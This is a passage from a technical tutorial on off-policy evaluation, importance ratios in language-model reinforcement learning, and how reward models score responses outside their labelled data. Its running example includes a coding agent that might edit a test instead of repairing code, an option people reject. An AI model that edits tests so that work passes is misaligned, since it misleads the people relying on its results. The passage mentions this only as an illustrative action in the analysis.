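The bias is minus the reward that the target policy would earn from unsupported actions, so it is −0.9 for the policy that always asks. Sachdeva and colleagues also define the support divergence, D(π|μ), as the average probability that the target policy gives to unsupported actions. It is 1 for the policy that always asks and 0.5 for the one that asks half the time.

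The formula shows that the estimator treats every action missing from the log as if it earned zero. The meaning of zero depends on how the company records outcomes. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the estimator scores a question nobody has asked as a certain failure. If success counts as 0 and failure as −1, it scores the same question as a certain success, along with every other missing action, including harmful ones.

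This becomes dangerous when a developer uses the estimate to choose a policy. The main theorem of Sachdeva and colleagues is that, for some reward distribution, picking the policy with the highest estimate can lose at least

(r_max − r_min) × the largest D(π|μ) among the candidate policies

even with infinitely many logs. The proof gives every logged action the lowest possible reward and every unlogged action the highest. No log from that policy could ever reveal the difference. As written, this construction needs rewards that are never negative, but negative rewards cause trouble in the other direction. In the paper's example, rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy spends 60% of its probability on unsupported actions, its estimate can be as high as −0.1, because the estimator counts those losses as zero.

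There is a cheap way to detect the problem. The expected weight under the logging policy is the sum of π(a|s) over supported actions, so

average weight + D(π|μ) = 1

in expectation. In the misleading log above, for the policy that asks half the time, the weights average 0.5 instead of 1, which shows that half of the policy's behaviour is missing from the data. The check can't tell an impossible action from one that is merely too rare to have appeared, but both are reasons to distrust the estimate. It also takes many logs to be accurate. The guarantee that Sachdeva and colleagues prove would require about 1.8 million logs to pin the average down to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, if the rarest supported action has a probability of 0.01. That is a worst-case bound, and in practice far fewer may be enough.

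### Restricting actions, filling in rewards or restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three ways to learn a policy from such data. One is to forbid every action the logging policy never takes. This makes inverse-propensity weighting unbiased again, but the coding agent could never learn to ask.

Another approach is to fill in a reward for each missing action. A conservative version assigns the lowest possible reward, since logging policies often avoid actions because they are bad. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this is identical to plain weighting. Later conservative scoring methods develop the same idea. A less conservative version fits a model to the logged rewards and uses its predictions for the missing actions. The remaining bias is the model's average error on those actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them.

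The third approach limits how much probability a learned policy may put on unsupported actions, say to 10% in total. This caps the possible damage but gives no information about whether the actions are good. The developer can estimate that probability from the average weight, without running the old policy again. In practice the constraint amounts to adding a constant to every reward and tuning the constant. The constant would not change which policy comes out best under full support, but when actions are missing, a positive constant favours the actions in the log and a negative one favours the others. Constants mattered for a similar reason under the sampler mismatch in the previous section.

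Sachdeva and colleagues ran experiments on two data sets where they knew the reward of every action. In one, built from the image collection CIFAR10, an action was a guess at which of ten kinds of object a picture showed, and a correct guess earned a reward of 1. They made the logging policy put progressively more probability on its most likely actions, and set every probability below 0.01 to zero.

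Plain weighting got worse as more actions became unsupported, and much worse when the researchers shifted the rewards from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. Forbidding unsupported actions also did badly, probably because the best action was often among them. Restricting the policy did well on both data sets. With 81% of actions unsupported, it reached 84.7% accuracy on CIFAR10 when the researchers chose the constant using only logged data, and 85.2% with the best constant. (The paper's table labels these figures error rates, but they must be accuracies, because the best constant gives the highest figures.) Doubly robust estimation, which combines weighting with a reward model, did about as well, but its accuracy fell substantially when the researchers hid some of the input features from the reward model. This change did not affect the restricted policies.

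Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting the policy, especially if the reward model might be wrong. But their cut-off at 0.01 kept every weight at 100 or below, so the experiments don't show how well the methods work for actions that are possible but extremely rare.

### What each estimator returns for a missing action

Researchers have developed several estimators to control the variance that large weights cause. They differ in how they handle an action that never appears in the log, but none can estimate its value from that log.

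Clipping replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. If the company clips weights at 10 in the original example, with 100 logged questions, the estimate for always asking falls from 0.9 to 0.09 and its standard error falls from 0.09 to 0.009. The estimate is more stable but far too low. A related method, trimming, drops the logs with large weights and would return 0 here. If the logs contain no questions, clipping also returns 0.

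If the target policy takes only actions missing from the log, every weight is zero and the self-normalised estimate is undefined. Otherwise, self-normalisation amounts to valuing the missing actions at the average of the target policy's other actions. For the policy that asks half the time, this gives an estimate of 0.70.

The direct method fits a model r̂(s,a) to the logged rewards instead of reweighting them, then averages the model's predictions over the actions that the target policy would take. For an action missing from the log, the prediction is an extrapolation. It may be accurate if the log contains similar actions, but there are no outcomes for the missing action to check it against.

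The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and uses the logged rewards to correct the model's errors:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σ_a π(a|sᵢ) r̂(sᵢ,a) + wᵢ(rᵢ − r̂(sᵢ,aᵢ)) ]

With full support and correct logging probabilities, the correction cancels any bias from a model fitted on separate data. A better model reduces the variance. In the original example, a model that predicts a value of 0.7 for asking, when the true value is 0.9, gives a standard error of 0.036, close to the 0.03 that a perfect model would give. If no question appears in the log, the correction for asking is zero and the estimate equals the model's prediction. If the logging probability is 0.00001 and the log contains one successful question, the estimate jumps from 0.7 to 3.7.

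Wang and colleagues proposed SWITCH, an estimator that uses weighting for actions with a weight below some threshold and the reward model for the rest. In the SWITCH-DR version, the weighted part is doubly robust. They choose the threshold by minimising the estimated variance plus an upper bound on the squared bias. On ten classification data sets recast as bandit problems, SWITCH-DR beat the baselines overall, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

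The automatic threshold has a weakness with very rare actions, because it relies on the estimated variance. If the true logging probability of asking is 0.00001 and the log contains no questions, the estimated variance of plain weighting is zero, so the basic version of SWITCH does not switch to the model and returns a misleading estimate of 0. If the log contains one successful question, the estimated variance is enormous, so SWITCH uses the model and avoids the absurd estimate of 10 that plain weighting would give. SWITCH-DR returns the model's prediction in both cases.

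The next table shows the results when the logging probability of asking is exactly zero. It assumes plenty of logs and a reward model that is accurate for the logged actions and estimates the value of asking as g. A missing action effectively has an infinite weight, so SWITCH always uses the reward model for it.

| Estimator | Always ask (true value 0.90) | Ask half the time (true value 0.80) |
|---|---|---|
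| Inverse-propensity, clipped or not | 0 | 0.35 |
| Self-normalised | undefined | 0.70 |
| Direct method, doubly robust, SWITCH | g | 0.35 + 0.5g |

For a missing action, the two combined methods depend entirely on the same guess as the direct method. The benchmark by Voloshin and colleagues doesn't test which estimator handles this case best, because they made sure that every logging policy could take every action that the target policy could.

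### Bounds when the value can't be determined

An analyst can instead report the range of values that fit the data. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the target policy's value into a part from supported actions and a part from unsupported ones. The logs determine only the first part. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second part lies between 0 and the support divergence. For the policy that asks half the time, the value could therefore be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85. The current agent is worth about 0.70, so the analyst can't tell from the logs whether the change would be an improvement. For the policy that always asks, the range is 0 to 1, the same as it would be without any data.

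Intervals like this are known as Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. To narrow them, Khan and colleagues assume that an action's mean reward can't change too quickly from one situation to another:

|q(s,a) − q(s′,a)| ≤ L · d(s,s′)

Here d is a measure of distance between situations, and L is the most the action's value can change per unit of distance. Suppose the agent asks questions on short task descriptions, where asking succeeds 90% of the time, but never on long ones. If L is 0.1 and a long task is at distance 2 from the nearest short one, the value of asking there must be between 0.7 and 1. At distance 9 or more, the lower bound is 0, so the assumption no longer narrows the range.

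When there are several supported situations, the analyst uses the tightest bound that any of them implies. Unsupported situations never tighten each other's bounds, so the result has a simple formula. In tests on two partly simulated data sets, Khan and colleagues got valid intervals narrower than those without the smoothness assumption.

The logs contain no data for checking L where the action never occurs. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values to see how strong an assumption a conclusion needs. The choice of distance matters just as much and is hard to justify for a language model, because two prompts with nearly the same words can require different behaviour. If the agent has never asked a question in any situation, the method has no outcomes to extrapolate from, and the range remains 0 to 1.

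### Borrowing from similar situations

To get a single estimate instead of a range, the analyst needs information from another source, and each method of adding it relies on its own assumption.

*Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) uses situations close to a decision boundary. Suppose a company sends a coupon to every customer whose predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. The policy is deterministic, but customers just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, and only those above it receive the coupon. Comparing the two groups gives the coupon's effect near the threshold, provided that the mean reward for each action doesn't jump there. To evaluate an arbitrary policy, Narita and colleagues also assume that the difference in mean reward between any two actions is the same in every situation.

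In a simulation with 50,000 logs from a deterministic policy, their estimates had a typical error of about 0.055, against 0.342 for the direct method. The simulation favoured their method because it satisfied the constant-difference assumption exactly and the direct method used a model of the wrong form.

They also applied the method to real coupons at Mercari, an online marketplace. A simple comparison suggested that coupons reduced spending, because the company tended to send them to people who bought little. Near the threshold, coupons increased spending by an estimated 35% to 92% of the average, depending on how wide a band of customers they included. Without the assumption of constant differences, these estimates support lowering the threshold only slightly, which would send coupons to a few more customers.

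*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) uses earlier situations instead of nearby ones. Clinical guidelines may rule out a treatment for a patient's condition today, but some patients who had that same condition a month ago have since changed and are now eligible. Tamano therefore computes the weights from the earlier condition, where both policies may give the treatment some probability. The estimate is unbiased if, for a given earlier condition and treatment, the reward model's error doesn't depend on the patient's current condition. This requirement is demanding because it must also hold for current conditions in which nobody received the treatment, and the logs can't be used to test it there.

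### Borrowing from similar actions

If actions are numbers, such as doses or prices, the logs may not contain the target policy's exact action but may contain many close to it. *Doubly Robust Off-Policy Value and Gradient Estimation for Deterministic Policies* (Kallus and Uehara, 2020) gives logged actions more weight the closer they are to the target policy's action. This requires the mean reward to vary smoothly with the action, and the logging policy to choose nearby actions often enough. The mean squared error also shrinks more slowly with the amount of data n, in proportion to n^(−4/5) instead of 1/n, so a tenfold reduction takes about 18 times as much data instead of 10 times.

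For actions without a natural order, *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) assumes that hidden factors link them. In a film recommender, for example, data on some thrillers would inform the estimate for another thriller. Aouali proves that the learned policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of logged samples, even if the logging policy never takes some actions. This guarantee is an average over problems that fit the assumed structure, so it may not hold for an action that is unlike its apparent neighbours. In the coding example, asking a question and attempting a repair may have too little in common for data on one to help much in estimating the value of the other.

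Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies*, use the randomness in what users click. A website may always show a visitor the same ranked list, but the visitor could click any item on it. Their method weights each click by how much more or less likely it would be under the new ranking than under the old one. In their example with three items, ordinary weighting gives a defined weight to only one of the six possible rankings, while click-based weights are defined for all three items, at about 0.7, 0.8 and 2.4. The method assumes that what a user does after clicking doesn't depend on the other items shown. It can't evaluate an item that the old policy never displayed, because nobody could click it.

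### Borrowing from other domains

An action that is new in one place may be common in another. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) combines logs from a target domain, such as one hospital, with logs from similar domains. Its estimator, COPE, reweights the combined logs and uses a reward model to adjust for differences between the domains. The action must appear in at least one domain's logs. The estimate is unbiased if the model correctly predicts how the action's reward differs between the target and the other domains, but Natsubori and colleagues say they don't expect these predictions to be exactly right in practice.

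They tested COPE on data from a video app, where 1,411 users had watched nearly all the videos in the set. They created ten domains with different mixes of users and different logging policies, and up to 80% of the actions were new to the target domain. COPE had the lowest error throughout. With only one log per action in the target domain, the best alternative's mean squared error was 6.8 times COPE's. However, a given user responded to a given video in the same way in every domain, so the experiment didn't include the hardest part of the problem. A company could use COPE's approach if a second coding agent often asked questions, but it would have to assume that the two agents make equally good use of the answers, or model the difference. Otherwise it would need new evidence, either from trying the action or from people who judge what the action would have achieved.

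## Importance ratios in language-model training

Language-model training also uses importance weights, usually called importance ratios, to correct each update for data that came from a slightly different policy. This correction is needed even when a developer means to train only on the model's own fresh output.

### Why fresh data are already off-policy

One cause is that developers often generate a large batch of responses and split it across several updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the rest of the batch.

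An agent's rollouts vary greatly in length. To avoid waiting for the longest ones, many systems let separate machines keep generating with an older copy of the model while training continues. The technical report on the reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes taking five gradient steps between updates of the generating copy and discarding any rollout more than 40 gradient steps out of date.

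The least obvious cause is a difference in software. An inference engine built for speed generates the text, and a training engine computes the gradients. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they compute different probabilities for the same token.

The disagreement is much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks (experts), because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts are chosen. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared two engines on 6,000 positions in generated text. In an ordinary dense model, the engines' log-probabilities for a candidate token differed by more than 0.5 in 0.003% of cases. In a mixture-of-experts model, they differed by that much in 9.9% of cases, and the engines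 chose identical experts in all 24 layers at only 8% of positions. DeepSeek-AI records the experts chosen during generation and makes the training engine reuse them, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes as crucial for stable training. This probably doesn't remove the whole gap, because even where the engines chose the same experts, Yu and colleagues found that the differences had about three times the spread they had in the dense model.

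In the ratio π/μ, π is now the current policy and μ is the policy that generated the text. *Stale but Stable* splits the logarithm of this ratio into a part due to policy updates and a part due to the engines. In one pair of runs, the only difference was how often the generating copy received new weights. The run with updates every step held a benchmark score near 0.30, while the run with updates every eight steps peaked near 0.34 and then fell to about 0.14.

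### One token or the whole response

A developer can weight each token by its own ratio or weight the whole response by the product of its tokens' ratios. Suppose the coding agent asked a question with probability 0.01 when it generated the data, and the current policy asks with probability 0.02. If we treat the decision to ask as one token, that token has a ratio of 2. The current policy also reaches the tokens after the question twice as often, so they should count double too. The product gives them that weight, but token ratios leave them at about 1 because each ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for how often the policy reaches that point.

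Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, state the difference formally. With the product, the estimated gradient is unbiased for the true objective, provided μ could have produced every response that π could. With token ratios, it is unbiased for a surrogate that evaluates π's choices in situations that μ reached. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, bound the gap between the true objective and the surrogate by

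2 A_max (Σ_t ε_t)²

where A_max is the largest possible advantage and ε_t is the largest total-variation distance between the policies at position t (half the summed absolute differences in their probabilities). The gap can therefore grow with the square of the accumulated drift.

Most systems accept that error because the product is so noisy. Suppose the log-ratios of T tokens are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, centred at −σ²/2 so that each ratio averages 1. The second moment of one ratio is exp(σ²), and the second moment of the product is exp(Tσ²). For 1,000 tokens:

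| Spread σ per token | Second moment of one ratio | Second moment of the product | Median product | Effective sample size of 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0025 | 12 | 0.29 | 82 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 22,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

At a spread of 0.1, each token's ratio is usually within 10% of 1, yet a typical response gets a weight of 0.007. The average stays at 1 only because a few very rare responses have huge weights, and a batch of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. With 10,000 tokens and a spread of 0.05, the second moment of the weights would be about 72 billion. Real log-ratios are neither independent nor equally spread, so these figures illustrate how quickly the problem grows with length but don't estimate its size in any particular system.

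### The same disagreement moves a rare token's ratio further

Token ratios have their own difficulty with rare tokens. Let p be the training engine's probability for a sampled token, q the inference engine's, and k = p/q the ratio between them. Yu and colleagues measure the disagreement in log-odds:

ε = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q))

Substituting this into p/q gives an exact identity:

k = p + (1 − p) exp(ε)

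The factor 1 − p shrinks the effect of a disagreement when the token is likely. The table also shows how large ε must be before k exceeds 2, a common cap.

| Token's probability p | Ratio when ε = 1 | Ratio when ε = 3 | ε at which the ratio reaches 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.001 | 2.72 | 20.1 | 0.69 |

A cap of 2 allows a very large disagreement between the engines about a near-certain token but takes effect at a modest disagreement about a rare one. This would do little harm if the engines disagreed mainly about rare tokens, but Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of ε varied by a factor of only 1.8 across confidence levels, while the typical size of ln k varied by a factor of about 320,000. Most of the weight that a fixed cap removes therefore comes from low-confidence tokens, even though the engines disagree about them roughly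 as much as they do about other tokens.

Leaving the ratios uncapped is risky too. On about 511,000 tokens scored with a trained mixture-of-experts model, exp(ε) averaged 7.07 and its square averaged 9.2 million, so at least one token had an exp(ε) above a million, and such weights would have an effective sample size of about three tokens. The factor 1 − p makes the actual ratios less extreme. (1 − p)exp(ε) averaged 0.16 and its square averaged 22.9, but the effective sample size is still no more than about 6% of the tokens. Ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

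### Clipping, capping and masking

PPO clipping is the oldest of the common remedies, and developers designed it to limit policy change, not engine mismatch. For a token with ratio r and advantage A, PPO maximises

min(r A, clip(r, 1 − c, 1 + c) A)

where the clip function holds r between 1 − c and 1 + c, and c is often around 0.2. If the advantage is positive, the sample stops pushing the token's probability up once r exceeds 1 + c. If the advantage is negative, it stops pushing the probability down once r falls below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, one batch can raise a token from 0.5 to 0.6 before its own samples stop contributing, but a token at 0.001 only to 0.0012.

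The importance ratio is a poor measure of how much a policy has changed because, as *Stale but Stable* points out, a rare action can have a very large ratio while little probability moves. Raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 10 but moves less than 1% of the total probability, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2 and moves 10%.

Clipping does not limit the term when the advantage is negative and the ratio is above 1. In a failed response, a token that μ rarely chose and π now favours can therefore dominate an update. Microsoft AI traced sudden spikes in gradient size to these unclipped cases and added an outer limit of 50 on every ratio.

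The methods that target engine mismatch act on k. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) caps k, and IcePop gives a token zero weight if its k falls outside a fixed interval. At the sequence level, Seq-TIS caps the product of k over the response, and Seq-MIS applies a mask based on that product. GSPO instead clips the geometric mean of a response's token ratios, which keeps the ratio from growing with length.

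Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which limits the disagreement instead of the ratio. Capping exp(ε) at 1 + λ is the same as replacing k with

min(k, 1 + λ(1 − p))

With their default λ of 2.3, the largest ratio CIS permits is 1.02 at p = 0.99, 2.15 at p = 0.5 and 3.30 at p = 0.001, so rare tokens keep more weight than they would under a cap of 2. They trained each of three mixture-of-experts models three times with each method on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

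| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Seq-TIS | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Seq-MIS | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS scores highest on every model, but it leads the next best method by 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. On the first model, every other positive λ tested scored below IcePop. The ranking of the other methods changes from model to model, with GSPO second on the largest and last on the smallest.

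Their ablations give better evidence that it matters which tokens lose weight. On the first model, a fixed cap of 1.13 reduced the weight of 4.3% of tokens, close to CIS's 3.8%. Average accuracy fell to 8.9%, far below the untrained model's, though results varied widely between runs. Raising the small ratios as well as capping the large ones reduced average accuracy to 6.0%.

With exact ratios, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the expected gradient. Han and Hu show that this is no longer true once a developer caps, clips or masks the ratios. Suppose μ chose two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and π now gives each 0.5. The exact ratios are 0.56 and 5. A cap of 2 lowers the second action's expected weight from 0.5 to 0.2. If both actions earn a reward of 1, the average update is zero with exact ratios, but with the cap it lowers the second action's logit by 0.15 times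 the learning rate. Han and Hu also show that, with token ratios, subtracting the group's average reward doesn't generally remove this bias.

### Letting the batch or the whole response decide

A fixed cap has to work for every batch, including those with hardly any mismatch. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) describes P3O, a method that sets the cap from the data. P3O computes the effective sample size of the batch's token ratios as a fraction e between 0 and 1, and gives each token a weight of min(r, e), where r is the token's ratio. It also adds a penalty, with strength 1 − e, for moving away from the sampling policy.

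If every ratio is 1, e is 1 and the update is the same as GRPO's. If 999 tokens in a batch of 1,000 have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 100, the effective sample size falls to 11%. Every token's weight then drops to 0.11, and the penalty rises to 0.89 of full strength. In a batch of 100,000 tokens, the same outlier would lower e only to 0.91. Since e never exceeds 1, P3O never gives a token extra weight, however much more likely it has become.

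Fakoor and colleagues tested P3O with a deliberate mismatch, generating text from Qwen3-8B-Base in 8-bit arithmetic and training the model in 16-bit. By iteration 30, GRPO had fallen below the untrained model on all five benchmarks, while P3O was still above it.

Other methods discard whole responses. DeepSeek-AI drops a response if its advantage is negative and the average log-ratio shows that the current policy has become much less likely to write it. The company reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. *CARM* (2026) tested the restriction to negative advantages on Qwen3.5-9B, using its own measure of mismatch. The model scored 75.6% on three years of AIME competition problems when every mismatched response was masked, and 60.3% when only those with negative advantages were, which suggests that successful responses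 can also be too stale to learn from.

FlashREINFORCE, the method of Hu and colleagues, also rejects responses regardless of reward. For each sampled token it computes

d = μ ln(μ/π) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − π))

where μ and π are the two policies' probabilities for that token. It averages d over the response and drops the response if the average exceeds a threshold. This is the KL divergence for a two-way choice between the sampled token and everything else, so it reflects how much probability has moved. A token that goes from 0.001 to 0.01 scores 0.007, and one that goes from 0.5 to 0.6 scores 0.020.

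Hu and colleagues reject whole responses because masking single tokens leaves the remaining tokens in a context that the current policy might not produce. In their experiments, both alternatives failed too late for a short run to reveal the problem. Training with token masking collapsed near update 1,200, and a run without any rejection stopped improving after about 4,000 updates. The full method was stable for 6,000 updates and raised accuracy on AIME problems from 21.7% to 33.7%.

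Averaging over a response hides a single decisive choice. If the coding agent has become ten times as likely to ask a question, and nothing else has changed, the token that makes this choice adds 0.00007 to the average of a 1,000-token response. The experiments used thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01, so the response passes. FlashREINFORCE doesn't clip token ratios either, so the decision to ask gets a weight of 10 and each later token gets a weight of about 1.

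In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) try to avoid large ratios by rejection sampling. Their method accepts a sampled token with probability r/M, where M is the largest ratio of any candidate at that position. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio. Accepted tokens follow the current policy's distribution, as Li and colleagues argue, but rejected tokens no longer follow the sampling policy's distribution, which their ratios assume. The conclusion that the gradient stays the same on average is therefore unjustified. For example, the token with the largest ratio is always accepted and gets a weight of 1. If that token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.1, its weight should be 10, so the method removes the entire correction. The method improved results on mathematics and search tasks, probably because it damps large ratios,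 as a cap does.

### When the sampler sets the probability to zero

Top-p and top-k sampling set μ to exactly zero for the tokens they remove, which leaves the ratio undefined for those tokens. This never causes a division by zero, because the removed tokens never appear in the data. *Adaptive Decoding Methods for Token-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if the training engine uses the full softmax with the same parameters, the ratio of any token that does appear equals the combined probability of the kept set. With top-p at 0.97, every ratio therefore lies between 0.97 and 1, which looks harmless.

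Under the full softmax, penalizing the top candidate raises the probability of all the other tokens, including those the sampler removed. The sampler can't draw the removed tokens, so training can't penalize them for failures until they become likely enough to enter the kept set. This may explain why Microsoft AI's runs diverged within a few steps when its training step included the removed tokens.

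The usual solution is to record which tokens the sampler kept and exclude the others from the softmax in training. DeepSeek-AI and Microsoft AI both do this. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate computers, specifies that training must reuse the recorded set rather than compute a new one from the current model. A new set might leave out the token the agent chose. Microsoft AI found that keeping a larger set helps exploration but increases the overhead of transferring the records, and settled on a top-p of 0.97.

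Replaying the mask makes the ratios valid by limiting training to the kept tokens, but for a near-deterministic policy this can leave nothing to train. If the coding agent's three options were single tokens, top-p at 0.97 would keep only the repair, with a rescaled probability of 1 in both engines. The ratio would be 1 and the gradient would be zero whatever the reward, so the update would not directly change the probability of any of the three options. Those probabilities could still change through training on other text, since the same parameters produce every probability.

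Turning truncation off, as *Stale but Stable* does, restores a small chance of sampling each option. Even then, 28% of batches of 128 coding-agent runs would contain no question, and 88% would contain no test edit. Every method in this section keeps rare tokens from destabilising training by multiplying the contribution of a token or response already in the batch, usually by less than the exact ratio if the token was rare. These methods can't help evaluate an action that is missing from the batch, and they don't correct a mistaken reward, such as the 0 for asking.

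## How reward models score responses unlike their training data

A reward model can score an action that doesn't appear in any log, but the score doesn't show how many labels support it, if any. The score's reliability depends on which responses people compared and how the model generalizes from those comparisons to other text.

### Training on comparisons

The two responses in a labelled comparison answer the same prompt and usually come from the starting policy. Developers fit the score r by minimising the average, over all labelled pairs, of

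−ln σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here y_w is the preferred response and y_l is the other one. The loss is called the Bradley–Terry loss, after the 1952 model it is based on. Training on each label raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. That amount is proportional to σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)), the probability the model gave to the opposite preference, so a label the model already predicts with high probability changes the scores little.

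The labels cover whatever the starting policy tends to do. Suppose the company samples 10,000 pairs of runs from the coding agent and has people compare them:

| Pair | Expected number |
|---|---|
| Two repairs | 9,781 |
| A question and a repair | 198 |
| A test edit and a repair | 20 |
| Two questions | 1 |
| A question and a test edit | 0.2 |

Almost 98% of the labels compare one repair with another. They say nothing directly about whether to ask the user or edit the test.

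### Labels determine only differences

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. So a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show that the first response is better.

Comparisons also have to link the responses to each other. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) cites a 1957 theorem by Ford, which applies when each item has its own score. A finite set of best-fitting scores exists, and is unique up to adding the same constant to every score, exactly when a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. If nobody has compared items in one group with items in another, a different constant can be added to each group's scores without changing the fit. If one group won every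 comparison with the other, widening the gap between their scores always improves the fit, so no finite gap is best.

The agent's three options can be treated as items with one score each. If people prefer the question to the repair in 70% of the 198 pairs, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.16. If people reject the test edit in all 20 of its pairs, its best-fitting score is minus infinity, so in practice its score depends on when the developer stops training. The gap between a question and a test edit comes almost entirely from comparing each of them with repairs, which assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as a case where no set of scores can reproduce the preferences.

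Nearly every real response is unique, so most appear in only one comparison and Ford's condition fails. Reward models still work because one network scores every response, so a label for one response changes the scores of others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical theory doesn't carry over directly to this case. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the theory's main lesson still applies: two responses have comparable scores only if similar comparisons in the training data connect them. If people compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for ranking a poem against a program.

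### Where the score of an unseen response comes from

A typical reward model is a language model with an added learned vector u. The network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers h, called a hidden representation, and the score is the dot product u·h. Since any text has a hidden representation, the model gives any text a score. The loss doesn't train the model to indicate its uncertainty, although ensembles and pessimistic scoring, covered later, are attempts to add such a signal.

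Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one label changes the score of a response outside the training set. If training changes only u, a step with learning rate η on a pair (y_w, y_l) changes the score of another response y by

Δr(y) = η σ(r(y_l) − r(y_w)) · h(y)·(h(y_w) − h(y_l))

The unseen response's score rises if its representation is more aligned with that of the preferred response than with that of the rejected one. This works well when representations capture meaning. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained reward models on four ways of agreeing with a statement and four ways of disagreeing. The models ranked paraphrases of those responses perfectly. Models that computed the score from a language model's log-probabilities ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly, because their scores depended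 heavily on the exact tokens.

Under the formula, training moves u only along the differences h(y_w) − h(y_l), so the reward model's blind regions are the directions in which no labelled pair differs. Suppose h has two entries, one for the quality of a repair and one for whether the response asks a question. If every labelled pair contains two repairs, the second entry never differs within a pair, and its weight in u keeps its starting value. If that value is 0.3, the model adds 0.3 to the score of every question, although no label supports the increase.

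Real representations are less tidy, and training usually changes them. A question's score then also depends on what it shares with good and bad repairs, such as length or tone. The score may be right, but the score alone doesn't show whether it came from relevant labels or from a coincidental similarity in style.

### Why unlimited labels may not be enough

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how training with a KL penalty of strength β moves the policy away from the labelled responses. The ideal final policy multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the reward model's score. With β = 0.05, if one response scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. The reward model's accuracy therefore matters most on responses that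 may have been extremely rare when people provided the labels.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that more labels from the starting policy can't fully solve this. Let L₁ be the reward model's expected loss on pairs from the starting policy π₁, and L_i its expected loss on pairs from the current policy π_i. With unlimited labels, ordinary training finds the parameters θ° that minimise L₁. The current policy needs the parameters θ* that minimise L_i, and by definition

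L_i(θ°) ≥ L_i(θ*)

The two sides generally differ if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, because the best approximation then depends on which responses are common.

For example, suppose that each of the first two clarifying questions raises a response's true score by 1 and each further question lowers it by 1. The reward model can't capture this because it only multiplies the number of questions by a weight. If the starting policy asks at most two questions, the best weight is +1, however many labels people provide. For a later policy that asks three to five questions, the best weight is −1. The original model gives a response with five questions a score of 5, but its true score is −1.

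A more flexible model could represent the turning point, but labels on responses with zero to two questions wouldn't show where it is. Imperfect models and missing responses are therefore separate problems. If the model could represent preferences exactly and the starting policy gave every response some probability, unlimited labels would in principle fix both.

### Reweighting the labels

Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift with importance weights, as off-policy estimators do, but apply them to the reward model's loss. The weight of a labelled pair is

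w = [π_i(y_w|s) π_i(y_l|s)] / [π₁(y_w|s) π₁(y_l|s)]

The probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l cancels out because it doesn't depend on which policy generated the two responses. Minimising the weighted loss approximates training on comparisons of the current policy's responses, without new labels.

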